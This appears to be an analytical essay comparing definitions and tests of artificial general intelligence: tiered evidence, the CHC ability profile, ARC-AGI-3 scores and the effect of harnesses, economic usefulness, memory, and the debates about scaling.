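The simplest test is whether a system succeeds at many different kinds of task. In a February 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarises for the University of California. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers.

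Part of their evidence is a Turing test, in which judges hold conversations and try to tell people from machines. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an extract from the comment, reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

The tiers are modeled on how people judge one another, and a person who reaches a higher tier has nearly always passed the lower ones. AI hasn't followed that order. An Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem in December 2026, which is surely a third-tier result, at least in mathematics. Yet a few weeks earlier, Hong had found no model that met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff's everyday work, much of which requires the practical reasoning in the second tier.

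### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten broad abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which scores tend to rise and fall together in over a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

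| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another seven points came from reasoning about new problems. The tests in these areas are mostly separate, fairly short tasks, so the gain is hard to explain by better stability on long tasks.

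Each ability's score is capped at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the theorems that AI has proved since then would add no points. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the cap because they want to find gaps that strengths elsewhere can hide. But adding up the points also hides gaps. A model with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score 90, which sounds close to success, but it might, for example, be unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

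*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that this definition leaves out acting on one's own initiative and doesn't specify whether a model may pass by responding to prompts. A model could therefore score 100 and still need someone to tell it what to do next. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score doesn't directly predict which jobs AI can automate.

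### Efficiency in learning something new

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, has long objected to measuring intelligence by what a system already knows. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, passing every exam after training on much of the internet is very little evidence of general intelligence.

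In March, Chollet (2026) introduced the third version, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but is not told what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win. The score depends on how many actions the agent uses on each level compared with first-time human players, and 100% means the agent matched or beat the human figure on every level.

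When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.51% on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another setup.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With the better setup and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now says Astra has reached human parity on this measure. It also observed that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This all-or-nothing pattern within each game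 probably makes the overall rise look more sudden than the underlying improvement.

Efficiency here means using few actions. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay people for nearly 1,500 attempts at a game at the rates ARC Prize paid its testers. The score also doesn't account for prior experience. A person brings a childhood's worth, while Astra was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read and may have practiced on similar games.

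ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but doesn't claim it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### How much of the score comes from the software

ARC Prize calls a scaffold a *harness*. With its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, the model's hidden reasoning also survives from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports most of the newer results:

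| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter score for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. But its scores for the other three models match their adapter results. The choice of harness changes which model ranks first. Depending on the harness, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are either 31 percentage points apart or almost tied.

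For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. On the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit presumably came from better handling of the history.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes trying the same two aids on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains why they helped. The official software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time.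 The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. Astra scored 99.9% with the same kind of help, on games where Sol had done worse than on the public ones, so most of the difference between 38% and 99.9% must come from the model.

### Economic usefulness

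OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (October 2026) points out that the puzzle scores don't show whether Astra meets this standard, and that OpenAI reported no result for it on GDPval, a test based on professional work. Astra's results on freelance projects suggest that it doesn't meet the standard, and even Fable 5.2 fails more of these projects than it completes.

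Outperforming people at most jobs is the test that matters most to an employer, but it is an odd test of intelligence. No single person would pass it. A large enough collection of specialised programs could, even if none of them could learn anything outside its specialty. The result also depends on things that have little to do with intelligence, such as whether the agent has the right software and whether clients will talk to it.

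### Whether endurance is part of intelligence

ARC Prize (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test in which agents must "perceive, explore, plan, and act across long horizons". This makes endurance part of one of the main tests of general intelligence, and there is a good argument for including it. An agent on a long task has to plan, notice when something has gone wrong, work out why and change what it does. For example, a bookkeeper might find in June that a March refund was entered backwards, trace the cause and change how she records refunds. A model that can't do this seems to lack a part of intelligence, rather than being an intelligent system with a high error rate.

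The argument works only for long tasks in which the agent has to discover or repair something along the way. Success at other long tasks is mostly evidence of accuracy rather than intelligence. Keeping a running total for a thousand turns, for example, takes no exploration or planning. Meyerson and colleagues' system made over a million correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi with a small model and a voting rule, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

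Another reply, which applies to any kind of task, is that outside software can supply the endurance. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4% with no change to the model's parameters. Games that went badly got a second run with more reasoning, and the better score counted. The agent in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model made to fit on one graphics card. It tests its guesses in short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts.

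The reply is right about the scores, but Schema and the Provider Adapter contribute very different things. Schema gives the model a method of inquiry that especially suits games with fixed rules, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning without supplying a method. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few notes to go on would also play badly, so preserving a model's reasoning looks more like removing a handicap than adding intelligence.

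A further experiment complicates the reply. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code, and it built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers could not run code. That is fair when comparing Astra with those testers. But if the model writes the software that keeps it on track, someone else no longer has to supply the endurance.

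Knowing how often people must change the harness, the software around the model, would help show where a system's generality comes from. If one harness works unaltered for puzzle games, bookkeeping and legal research, the generality probably comes from the model. If engineers have to write a new harness for each kind of work, they are supplying part of the generality themselves.

### Learning that lasts beyond one task

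In ARC-AGI-3, an agent does all its learning within a game. Hendrycks and colleagues test for learning that lasts longer, such as remembering the gist of a story after a delay, following a user's preference weeks later without a reminder, or carrying out a procedure when someone mentions its name. They call this ability long-term memory storage, and it is the only one of the ten abilities on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

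A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it learns during a task lasts only as saved text. The parameters of Frieder's agent are likewise never trained on the test games, and its notes are its only memory of them.

Whether saved notes count as learning depends partly on how learning is defined. A file is better than any person at exact recall, which is on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, and a shop would do well with a note that one supplier always sends refunds under a different company name. But a note helps only if the agent reads it at the right moment, and some of what an experienced bookkeeper knows, such as the feeling that a balance looks wrong, is hard to write down.

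It is less clear that general intelligence requires lasting memory. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on an IQ test. He also improved with practice at tracing a shape in a mirror, though he didn't remember having tried it before. An agent with a notes file has roughly the opposite limitation, since it can look up what happened but doesn't improve with practice. Molaison would fall short of AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, though few people would say that he lacked general intelligence. But he could not have held most jobs, so lasting learning is probably best seen as a requirement for usefulness.

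This score didn't change between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the total doubled. If lasting learning has to happen in a model's parameters, these results are no evidence that building larger models of the same kind will produce it.

### What researchers thought in 2025

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two thirds of the respondents were in universities. They answered before GPT-5 and nearly all the long-task results of 2025 and 2026, so the survey shows how unpopular "scale alone" was among researchers at the time but is a poor guide to what they think now. The question also didn't define "current approaches", so two people who expected the same outcome could have answered differently if only one of them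 counted reinforcement learning as a new approach.

### The view that today's models already qualify

Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge AI by the same kind of evidence we use for people. They note that nobody asks a physicist to prove general intelligence by writing good poetry. People have general intelligence to different degrees and in different forms, they argue, and having it doesn't require outdoing everyone else. They accuse sceptics who always predict failure just beyond the latest success of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism", in a comment quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026).

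That charge is partly fair in the case of ARC Prize, which has replaced its test each time AI got close to solving it. ARC Prize replies that the series is meant to measure whatever gap remains, and so far it has chosen tasks that ordinary people can do. That may change with the next version. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas. If ordinary people can't pass it either, a model's failure would not show that the model lacks human-level general intelligence.

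*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. The first can be a modest claim about flexible problem solving, but many people take the second to mean a machine that can take over most human work. A model can therefore meet the first description while being far from the second.

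The comparison with people is a more serious problem. An olympiad medal is good evidence of wide ability in a teenager, because human abilities tend to go together. Models' abilities often don't, as the accounting exams showed, so the same result is much weaker evidence of wide ability in a model. Chen and colleagues have a stronger argument when they point to the variety of things that models can do, since that doesn't rely on one success to predict another.

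### The view that more scale will be enough

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence. The equation is hard to test because intelligence has no natural unit, but in practice it implies that spending more will keep making models more intelligent.

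The best argument that scaling produces general intelligence is the record of failed predictions about its limits. Models went from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed around the weaknesses of such models. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that gain came from more computing power, because the company also used more reinforcement learning and better ways of handling context. Tiny models can also do surprisingly well on the older puzzles. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's competition winner scored 24% on the private version.

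### The view that scale needs new methods as well

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, this time with very big computers. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours, and most of us would expect the second to have the better career.

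ARC Prize (2025) took a similar position that December, writing that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". It had already ranked reasoning models alongside the invention of language models, so by its own account at least one essential idea was very recent.

Astra's efficiency on unfamiliar games is evidence against Sutskever only as far as learning within a single game is concerned. His complaint was about how much practice a model needs during training, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count. Astra may resemble a student who has practised for a million hours and can now pick up any similar game in minutes. To test this, researchers would have to vary the amount and kind of training and measure how well the resulting models learn games unlike any they have practised on.

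### The view that scale alone fails

In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, written in late 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus restates a case he had been making since 2022. He argues that language models will keep having trouble with facts, reasoning, unusual cases and generalisation however much data they get, and so will never be reliable enough. He wants AI to borrow from human cognition, especially through *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

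Some leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, usually guess when they don't know a fact, which still supports the charge of unreliability. The broad prediction about reasoning has done badly, because it is hard to reconcile with a year in which AI settled several famous mathematical problems.

The ARC results partly support both sides. Astra wrote its notes in a compact algebraic shorthand that recorded each object's position and the exact order of moves, and Schema turns every game into a program. Marcus could fairly call both approaches neurosymbolic. But nobody built the shorthand into Astra, a neural network that invented it when needed. This is evidence that symbols matter, but also that engineers don't have to build them in.

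In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a symbolic program with no neural network on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It scored 13.3% for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it reached 31.5% on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the combination beats either part alone. This is plausible for small systems on a small budget, but frontier general language models now score above 90%.

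Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more limited argument in a 2024 essay about the myths of scaling. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They thought the smoothness of scaling laws had misled people about models' abilities, and that developers were already near the limit of good training data. Nothing since has refuted their main claim, because no company has built its leading models by scaling alone. Their warning about data looks too pessimistic so far, because developers have gained a lot from better text and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026.

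In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described advanced AI as transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. This is largely consistent with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and counted those as both transformative and normal.

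They now emphasise "a growing chasm" between tasks that a program can check and open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve. They also think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI finds it. On that view, when a model passes a test of general intelligence matters much less than the companies and their critics tend to assume.
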